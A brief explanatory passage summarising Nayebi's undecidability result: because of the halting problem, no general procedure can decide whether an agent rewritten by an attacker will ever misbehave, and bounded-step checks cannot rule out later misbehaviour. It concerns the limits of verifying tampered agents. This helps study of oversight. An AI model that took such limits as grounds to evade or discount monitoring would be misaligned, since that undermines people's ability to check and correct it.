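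Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide, for any agent an attacker has rewritten, whether it will ever misbehave. Such a procedure could also decide whether any given computer program eventually stops, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Checking an agent over a limited number of steps is feasible, but it doesn't show whether the agent will misbehave later.
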